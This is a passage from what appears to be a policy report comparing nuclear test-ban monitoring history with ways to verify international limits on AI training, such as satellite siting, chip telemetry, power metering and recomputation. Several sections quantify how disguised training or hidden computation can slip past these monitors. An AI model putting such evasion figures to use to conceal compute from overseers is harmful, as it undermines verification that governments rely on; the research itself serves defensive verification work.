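Rich countries can build their own networks that overlap with the IMS. In 2011 the US military network had 40 seismic stations around the world and shared data from only some of them with the IMS. The network's chief scientist said that foreign hosts could decide whether to contribute their data to the IMS, because the United States would receive it either way. If a host stops sending data to the IMS, the United States may therefore still have other readings, while most member states lose the only ones they had.

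## Whether better monitoring led to the test ban

Governments agreed to ban nuclear tests before they built most of the network that now monitors for them, though scientists had been working on ways to monitor a ban since 1958. A comprehensive ban came almost thirty years after seismologists solved the monitoring problem, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the main obstacle.

### The Conference of Experts

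In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. According to Richards and Zavales, Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would work out the details. American officials thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three junior observers.

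Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the RAINIER test. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and expected existing earthquake stations to monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who headed the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend it.

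Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The experts' report gave only the range, as a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* shows. The five-kiloton standard was also a compromise, between a network the Soviet Union would accept and one the Americans thought adequate, and was not based on a judgement about how small a test could be and still matter militarily.

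The experts left open who would decide when to inspect. Western governments wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Formal negotiations began in October 1958, and a dispute over data soon followed. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to their latest underground tests, Penney's network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this mistake to the Air Force's inflated count of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that the error took years to find. If the two sides had shared an earthquake catalogue, they might have found it in months. Still, the Soviet side at first refused even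 to discuss the new measurements, because the instruments were not the type the experts had specified.

The two sides nevertheless came close to a deal in 1960, when official American estimates of how well monitoring would work were near their lowest. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, which it then equated with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted that limit, provided that there was a temporary moratorium on tests below it. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and planned to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban in Kennedy's arms control agency, writes that this ended any chance of agreement under Eisenhower (Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*).

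### Three inspections or seven

Under Kennedy the dispute narrowed to the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory.

| Date | American request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Better measurement helped reduce the number of inspections the United States demanded. By 1962, the Vela research programme had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40, and above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170. In *Letter from President Kennedy to Macmillan, July 27*, Kennedy wrote that the new data substantially reduced the number of events the system would have to deal with, but did not justify giving up inspections altogether. This is the clearest sign in these years that monitoring research changed a government's position.

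Better monitoring did not make the new American position more convincing in Moscow. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argued in January 1963 that the United States had halved its inspection quota because the earlier one had no foundation. The Soviet side had always treated the number as a political choice, but Washington had insisted that it followed from the science, so each scientific revision made the previous demand look arbitrary.

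A rough calculation shows how much the extra inspections would have helped. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of Kennedy's arms control agency, expected 40 to 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union. He told the CIA's director, John McCone, that intelligence might explain as many as half of them, according to McCone's account in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Suppose 25 suspicious events remained and inspectors chose among them at random.

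| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% |
| 7 | 28% | 84% |

Seven inspections would have deterred a series of tests much better than three, though inspectors would still have had to find evidence. But the arithmetic cannot show how much deterrence is enough. Foster thought six inspections would be acceptable, and Kennedy had privately authorised a settlement at five.

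The Soviet government never explored that possibility, partly because of a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered to accept two to four inspections, and in December 1962 he agreed to two or three as a concession to Kennedy. According to Foster, in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*, Dean gave no number at a first meeting and said eight to ten at a second. British prime minister Harold Macmillan may have added to the confusion. He recalled in *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* that he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three in Moscow in 1959. Macmillan also found it hard to see how three inspections could be safe for the Soviet Union if four to seven were not.

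American and Soviet officials met ten times in January 1963, with British officials joining them partway through. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise at possible sites for automatic stations. The Western side hoped to accept fewer inspections in return for better ones, but the Soviet representatives would discuss only the number. At the last meeting, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31, among U.S.S.R., U.K. and U.S. Interlocutors*, they complained that Khrushchev's initiative "should not be submerged in technical discussions". Kennedy thought the Senate would never have accepted two or three inspections after the government had so recently asked for twenty, and Goodby agrees.

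That spring the United States and Britain reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, a little over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Because any inspectors could have exposed that weakness, better instruments could have helped only by making inspectors unnecessary.

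The negotiators made inspectors unnecessary by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions because each side could watch for these tests with its own instruments.

Seismologists' doubts therefore helped to prevent a complete ban in 1963, but they were not the only obstacle. In April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that a treaty was against the national interest unless it let the United States test below some detection threshold. Perfect seismographs would have strengthened that objection by eliminating the threshold. The military made its support for the limited treaty conditional on an extensive programme of underground testing, along with better monitoring.

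### Three decades without a complete ban

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do the monitoring Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have made monitoring about ten times more sensitive.

The standard here is a ban on underground explosions above magnitude 4.75. Later research showed that this magnitude corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site. The existing stations would have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia, and explosions hidden in large cavities remained a worry. A government that wanted to be sure of catching every small test could reasonably have rejected the ban. But a government that had been ready to accept a limit of 4.75 in 1960 had much less reason to refuse by 1970.

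To some extent, the limited ban led to better monitoring rather than the reverse. The biggest improvements came after the 1963 treaty, as seismologists practised on the underground tests it allowed. More than 1,500 of these took place over the next three decades, about one a week.

The later treaties also suggest that governments did not simply ban whatever they could monitor.

| Treaty | Signed | What it banned | In force |
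|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons | 1990 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | all nuclear explosions | not in force |

In 1963 the ban covered roughly what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1974 the limit was dozens of times larger than the smallest explosions seismologists could identify, which let both sides keep developing weapons. In 1996 the limit was zero, which no network could fully verify. If the terms had depended on monitoring, the limit should have come down gradually as detection improved.

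The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried again for a complete ban from 1977 to 1980. By their joint report of July 1980, they had moved far from their earlier quarrel over quotas. They planned to exchange seismic data, and any of them could request an inspection, though the state asked could refuse. They were also discussing high-quality seismic stations on each other's territory. The Soviet Union wanted ten in Britain and its territories, the same number as in each of the two much larger countries, although there was little seismological reason for so many. Britain offered to host one.

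Verification was still unfinished, but the talks failed mainly for other reasons. President Carter gave priority to a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. American weapons laboratories and military leaders wanted to keep testing. Relations with the Soviet Union collapsed after it invaded Afghanistan. The talks stopped in November 1980, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume them.

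### What changed around 1990

A decade later, governments began to stop testing before they had a treaty. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991 after a mass protest movement, and Gorbachev announced a new halt to Soviet tests that October. France suspended testing in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause and set a date for ending American tests. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993. Britain had to stop too, because it tested at the Nevada site.

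The end of the Cold War had reduced the demand for new warheads, and American laboratories were planning to maintain the old ones with computer models and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also set a deadline, calling for a complete test ban by the end of 1996 as part of the bargain to extend the treaty indefinitely.

These decisions did not depend on a sudden advance in monitoring. Useful stations already existed, but governments were choosing not to use them. *Nuclear test ban monitoring*, an article in *Science*, argued that open seismic networks should be used to check a ban and that politics had kept them out of the verification effort.

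### Whether the treaty would have been slower or weaker

The opposing view is that the long preparation still mattered because it let governments act quickly once they were willing. Console credits the last trial by the Group of Scientific Experts with helping to establish the technical ability to monitor the treaty. He is a seismologist judging his own group's work, but the timing supports his claim. The negotiators, who started in January 1994, could adopt a tested design for the seismic network and watch a prototype run during the talks.

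Goodby, a diplomat, makes a version of this argument in his account of 1963. His agency had drafted a limited treaty in the summer of 1962, which the Soviet Union rejected at once. When Khrushchev changed his mind a year later, the text was ready and the two sides finished it in under two weeks. Goodby thinks that without the agency the decisive steps would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term, which never came. He helped prepare the draft, so he has reason to value it, but the final treaty did closely follow the 1962 text, and the political opportunity could easily have passed.

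The case is weaker for the treaty's other networks. The Group of Scientific Experts worked only on seismology, yet in the same two and a half years the negotiators also agreed on the networks for sound and airborne radioactivity, without comparable joint trials. Governments had used similar methods for decades, and the experts of 1958 had endorsed them. Still, the comparison suggests that diplomats can agree on a network before anyone has tested it jointly. The drawback was that the CTBTO had to develop much of the infrasound system after the treaty was signed.

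Joint trials also did little to settle the hardest political questions. One was whether to allow very small explosions. Several nuclear powers wanted some exemption until France and the United States backed a complete ban in August 1995. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that Russia had categorically accepted the same ban. Another hard question was the old one of who could order an inspection. China wanted inspections to be difficult to order, and negotiators did not agree until the summer of 1996 to require approval by at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

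Without the seismic trials, the treaty would probably have provided for a less capable or less clearly specified seismic network, and it might have missed its deadline. Missing the deadline could have been serious, because India was already blocking agreement in Geneva and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly to get it adopted. This suggests that the trials helped governments make better use of an opportunity to agree on a treaty, but they did not create that opportunity.

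### The Senate vote and the scientists' replies

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Some opponents doubted that old warheads would stay reliable without tests. Others argued that a ban on all explosions was impossible to verify. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported other arms control treaties, called the treaty's verification ineffective. Days before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. Senators also said that a country could hide a test in an underground cavity.

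In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that monitors could detect and identify explosions of a kiloton or more anywhere with high confidence, if nobody tried to hide them. It thought a state could not count on hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons, even in an underground cavity. It also judged that smaller secret tests would add little to the threat Russia and China already posed. A second committee reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved further and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, given enough money and skilled staff. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

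The dispute had changed less since the 1960s than the instruments had. In 1963 Foster put the detection threshold at one kiloton in granite and 10 to 20 in softer volcanic rock, and McCone worried about weapons the Soviet Union might develop without being detected. By 1999 the worry was mostly about tests below a kiloton or in cavities. Such tests can be useful to an experienced nuclear power, so the concern was at least partly legitimate. But no matter how much instruments improve, they will miss tests below some size, so a senator who wants certainty can always object.

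Vladimir Putin revoked Russia's ratification in November 2023 to match the American position, a reason that has little to do with monitoring. Russia said it would continue to host its monitoring stations and would not test unless the United States did.

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump also claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly, and Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to test. The event behind the American accusation against China in February 2026 was too small for the shared network to identify, so the accusation was hard to disprove and useful to anyone who wanted to resume testing.

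### Necessary, sufficient or an aid

Some ability to monitor was probably necessary for a ban that included underground tests. The United States refused such a ban in 1963 partly because it could not reliably tell tests from earthquakes, and no later president could have expected the Senate to accept one without a way to verify it. But that ability was not sufficient. All but fairly small explosions could be identified almost thirty years before the treaty, yet governments did not ban underground tests until they had largely lost interest in them.

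Better monitoring is therefore best seen as an aid to the test ban. In 1962 it led the United States to demand fewer inspections, and from 1994 it gave negotiators a seismic network they could adopt almost ready-made. It probably saved them time and strengthened the treaty's verification. It has not brought the treaty into force or stopped Russia from withdrawing its ratification, even though the network is far more capable now than when the treaty opened for signature.

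## What an AI monitoring network could measure

Seismologists detect an event, decide whether it was an explosion and estimate its yield. To monitor a limit on AI training, analysts would similarly have to find large data centres, tell whether they were training models or only running them, and estimate how many FLOP the training had used. Outsiders can already find very large data centres. For the other two tasks, they would need instruments that the host country has to let in, and most of those are still experimental.

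### Why the host has to cooperate

The physical signals from a training run are local. Its electricity use shows up on the local grid, and its cooling equipment releases heat into the air nearby. Its chips also produce magnetic fields, but these are so weak that a sensor has to be close to detect them. Outsiders therefore have no equivalent of the distant seismometers that recorded North Korea's nuclear tests.

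Monitors have more time to observe a leading AI training run than an explosion, because the run lasts weeks or months. Analysts could combine thousands of readings before reaching a judgement, and inspectors could arrive while the run was still under way.

The table lists the main signals. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology but depend on whether people disclose violations they know about.

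| Signal | What it shows | Who must cooperate | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Large sites, their growth and rough capacity | Nobody | In regular use |
| Grid power | Size of the load and, with a fast meter, its rhythm | Electricity company or data centre | Meters exist, but researchers have tested facility-level detection only in simulation |
| Chip inventories | The most computing a site could do | Data centre and chip makers | Inspectors could start now, but remote checks need more secure chips |
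| Chip telemetry | Whether a chip is training a model | Data centre and chip makers | Works on nine chip models, but without protection against tampering |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Data centre | Small pilot |
| Signed hardware records | What software and models a chip ran | Chip makers and data centre | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
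| Recomputation | Whether a declared job is genuine | Data centre, plus a computing cluster both sides trust | Small pilot |

### Finding data centres

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the research group finds a site's chillers in satellite images and uses them to estimate its power capacity. Its *Methodology* explains how the group also checks building permits and company statements, then estimates how much computing the site can do. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

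Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 AI sites, with a combined 15,700 MW for computing. The United States has the most large sites, but the method can also work elsewhere. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre in China. Estimates will probably be less certain in countries that publish fewer permits, because permits help to confirm what the images show.

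Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a warm cooling system in an infrared image suggests that a finished building is in use. The image does not show what the chips are computing.

Governments would also need to repeat each other's estimates. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A similar model from the company SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers. A government accused of hiding a data centre could reasonably ask to see every step of the analysis, as it can with an earthquake location.

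Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 1,000 H100s draw about 1 MW continuously, and that load would not distinguish them from outside. Large hospitals, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses draw similar amounts of power. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. As with earthquakes, lowering the size threshold adds many more ordinary cases to rule out.

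Public information is of limited help in identifying data centres used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a model to identify data centres built for AI from published details such as power capacity, cooling and equipment density. Few owners disclose what their sites do, so the model is trained on a small set of confirmed AI sites and a large set of unknown ones. Its results can help narrow down which sites to investigate, but they cannot confirm whether a particular site does AI work.

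### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Inspectors could also start counting chips in existing data centres straight away and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

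Several servers could in principle estimate a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be more than 600 km from the server. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply. Current chips do not protect their keys well enough for a treaty between rival states.

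An inventory shows how much computing a site could do. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. Large training runs do not keep every chip fully busy, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The site does about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^26 in about 29 days. From October 2023 to January 2025, American rules required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Even at full speed, these chips would need almost 12 days to reach that threshold, so inspectors who had counted them would know the shortest time a violation could take.

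At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and this site has 2.4 million a day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips do and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. If an operator could account for 97% of its chip-hours, the remaining 3% would take more than two and a half years to provide 10^26 FLOP. Someone has to check the register, using the other instruments.

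By the same arithmetic, a site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but a hundred such sites working together efficiently would need only 29 days. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so they want monitoring to cover small data centres too.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. During inference, a model passes the input through its weights once for each piece of text it produces. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then update the weights. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

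Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power use, temperature and memory use. They collected nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A program classified the readings in 30-second stretches. It was right 98.2% of the time, detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training.

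At that false-alarm rate, the program would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips in any half-minute at a site with 100,000 chips all running inference. Analysts could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that stayed flagged for days. That would not help if some legitimate job always resembled training, because the program would keep flagging the same chips for as long as the job ran.

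Disguised training was harder to catch. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises, which exploited knowledge of how the program worked, if that kind of disguise was new to the program. The program still caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is reassuring because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

Telemetry's main weakness is that it comes through software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say that a treaty would need chips that protect their readings from tampering and sign them digitally, and no such system is ready. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. These measurements give statistical signs that a chip is busy, but not a record of what it is doing.

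Inspectors could avoid this problem by bringing their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because the chip draws less power during them while it waits for its memory.

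They also recorded 680 examples of disguised training. The program caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four kinds of disguise, but between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during weight updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would give monitors more time.

A meter on the whole site's power supply is more realistic than a probe on every chip, which would be expensive and intrusive. The meter could detect the regular power swings of large training runs. Thousands of chips calculate together, then wait while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference usually produces no such pattern because requests arrive at irregular times.

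Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The beat drifts when a slow or overheated chip holds up the others, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a changing frequency. In five-minute recordings of undisguised training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary billing meter takes, and average each over no more than half a second.

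If each five-minute recording had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, each site would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day by combining a whole day's evidence. With this method, the most successful disguise they found went undetected in 13% of simulated runs. In a small real experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computing.

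The meter detects a regular beat, but other things besides training can produce one. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model might do so, and the power controls of one A100, an older Nvidia chip, produced a slower beat. Grid operators also want to smooth out the power swings that training causes. A data centre that installed batteries to do this could unintentionally hide its training from an outside meter, so the meter would have to go between the batteries and the chips.

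### What a power meter reveals about FLOP

The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 100 MW, or 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. A meter would show when the site started running near full load and whether it stopped. If the meter was fast enough, it might also show the beat of training. Analysts could estimate the FLOP from the energy used:

FLOP = (energy used − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

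Computation is difficult to infer from power draw because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an A100 chip. Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format, which determines how precisely the chip stores each number. If inspectors could confirm that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the range would shrink to between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule.

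That still leaves an error of up to a factor of two. The error is systematic, like the effect of the rock under Semipalatinsk, so measuring for longer does not reduce it. Unlike the Soviet Union, which could not change the rock, a data-centre operator can affect the error by choosing how its chips do their calculations.

Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared work could run without making the power reading look suspicious. They express it as a share of the machine's full capacity for declared work:

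hidden share = u × (e_high − e_low) ÷ e_hidden + overhead allowance

Here u is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest energy that each declared operation might need, and e_hidden is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might need. The allowance covers uncertainty about the chip's power use when it is not calculating. With 40% utilisation and the A100 measurements, the formula gives 0.4 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.11. A result above 1 is possible because the hidden work could use a faster number format. The hidden work must also fit into the chip's spare time, which limits it to 1.2 in this case. The highest value at any utilisation is 1.16.

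The table applies these results to the example site, which could do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day at full speed. In each row, inspectors know everything from the row above and something more.

| What inspectors know besides the power reading | Most hidden work they could miss, as a share of capacity | Hidden operations a day | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 |
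| Energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 34 |
| That hidden work is ordinary AI computing on an already active chip | 0.059 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 196 |

The first row is a theoretical worst case, and it counts operations that use very little energy and calculate nothing useful. In a test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without raising total energy above what the declared work could explain. At the example site, that would equal the computing in the whole 29-day training run. The lower figures also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors have no ready way to measure independently. Without it, rerunning the declared work would leave the limit near 1.

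Nobody has yet shown how these single-chip results apply to a whole data centre, but they show that a power meter alone cannot verify a cap on FLOP. A meter is more useful for detecting when a site has used much more energy than its declared work can explain, which inspectors could then investigate.

### Checking what the operator declares

Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other. Analysts, or software that both sides had approved, could check whether this traffic matched the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment close to the chips.

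Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler use of the network, limiting its speed. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything else. Text going in and out of a finished model would fit through the slow connections, but the much larger updates that chips exchange in training would not. Inspectors would check a physical connection instead of interpreting a signal, which seems easier to agree on, but operators would lose some flexibility.

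With signed hardware records, the chip itself would log what it ran and sign the log digitally, as IMS stations sign their data. This could give inspectors the most detailed evidence. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, such as checks on the software they load at startup. But a government would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be in the rival country. Existing chips that are not secure enough might also need replacing.

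Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware and comparing the results. If an operator has falsified 1% of its records, inspectors who rerun 300 randomly chosen pieces of work have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors need a way to tell these harmless differences from false records.

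A developer would not send its model to a rival's computers for recomputation, so both sides would have to build and guard a cluster that neither could secretly control. Harack and colleagues include such a facility in one scheme for verifying rules on data centres. Recomputation shows only that declared work is genuine. To find undeclared work, inspectors would still have to compare the declared total with the number of chips or the power used.

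### Trials under way in 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A government-funded team tries to defeat the testbed's instruments, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures.

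Publishing failures is important because developers of a monitoring method have reasons to be optimistic about it, as the American government was about CORRTEX. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification equipment, so Lucid's test results should be stronger evidence than Amodo's belief that the technology will work.

Amodo cites the Vela programme and the Joint Verification Experiment as models. The AI trials so far are closer to Vela, since they develop and test instruments and Amodo mentions no Chinese participants. In a trial like those in Geneva, scientists from both countries would analyse the same recordings separately and compare their answers. Such a trial would also need much more equipment than a few racks, because many of the unsolved problems involve thousands of chips working together.

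Further work has some political support. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

### The missing catalogue of ordinary behaviour

Seismologists can recognise an explosion partly because they have recorded so many earthquakes. AI monitors have no comparable collection of recordings from ordinary data centres. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate their facility because measurements at that scale belong to the companies that made them. Their training model followed published measurements, but they had to invent their inference model and could not check it against real recordings. Their 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to real sites only if ordinary inference behaves as they assumed.

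The classification studies on real chips are also small. The recordings from Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and a later study by Kimpson total about 143 chip-hours, an amount of activity the example data centre would produce in about five seconds.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours. A program learned what declared work looked like, without any examples of training, and flagged everything else, much as the International Data Centre screens out events that look natural. On a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

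The program's accuracy depended on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the program raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the reference included some training, the program could miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known examples, as seismologists did with the calibration pulse on every record.

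Recordings from one session were also not enough, because a reference based on about four minutes of inference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and a commercial site would have to record a far more varied workload.

A program trained on one collection of recordings may also fail on another. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on his own recordings from the same type of chip. When a model was reading prompts, one version wrongly labeled every recording as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the runs that contained hidden training. Ratios of P-waves to S-waves may likewise fail to identify events correctly when a method developed in one region is used in another.

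Training on data from more models of chip makes classification more accurate. Rahman and Tajdari's program was more than 99% accurate at classifying ordinary work on a ninth model after training on data from eight others. When it was trained on data from a single consumer chip, its error rate on data-centre chips was often above 50%.

A useful catalogue would cover many kinds of ordinary work, including scientific computing, on different chips and at several sites, over weeks or months. It would also cover idle periods and equipment faults, and list regular signals from power controls and cooling equipment, as gravitational-wave physicists list known disturbances in their detectors. Each recording would need a reliable account of what the chips were doing at the time. With enough recordings, governments could do what American officials could not in 1959 and estimate the likely number of false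 alarms before they argued about inspections.

Grid engineers already have a civilian reason to collect some of this data, because sudden changes in a data centre's load can disturb the power supply. Their measurements would help track the regular rise and fall in power use during training but would provide little information about individual chips. Rival states could collect more data from computing systems they ran together, and companies might contribute recordings if they could protect their business secrets.

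This catalogue would go out of date quickly, unlike a catalogue of earthquakes, because new chips, cooling systems and ways of running models would change what counts as ordinary. The countries involved would have to keep recording for as long as they wanted to rely on it.

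## Civilian AI systems that rival states could run together

AI monitors lack recordings of ordinary data-centre behaviour. Systems that rival states ran together could help supply them, but not every joint project would, and the history of nuclear monitoring suggests four tests for choosing one.

A candidate system should have a civilian benefit of its own. Such a benefit kept the American seismograph network open for decades after the Pentagon stopped paying for it. The benefit matters more if neither side can get it alone. Seismologists had a lasting reason to share data because they needed foreign stations to locate earthquakes accurately. The system should also produce data that would help verify a later agreement, while exposing few secrets. Finally, unlike the American network, it has to be run by more than one side, so that each can inspect the instruments and repeat the analysis.

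The table applies the tests to five candidates. Those marked "illustration" are worked examples and do not describe any government's plan.

| Candidate | Status | Benefit from sharing | Data for later verification | Secrets exposed | Run by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed, but details unsettled | High | Little | Depends on the incident | Yes |
| Joint model tests | Exist among friendly states; US–China exchange of methods expected | Moderate | Some, for rules on releasing models | Few for ordinary skills, many for weapons | Possible |
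| Pooled power data | Illustration | Moderate | Useful, if somebody records what the chips were doing | Some | Yes |
| Joint data centre | Illustration | High for costly science | Very useful | Depends on the work | Yes |
| Open satellite tracking | Exists; a jointly run version is an illustration | Low | Useful for finding large sites | Very few | Possible |

### Where researchers see the least risk

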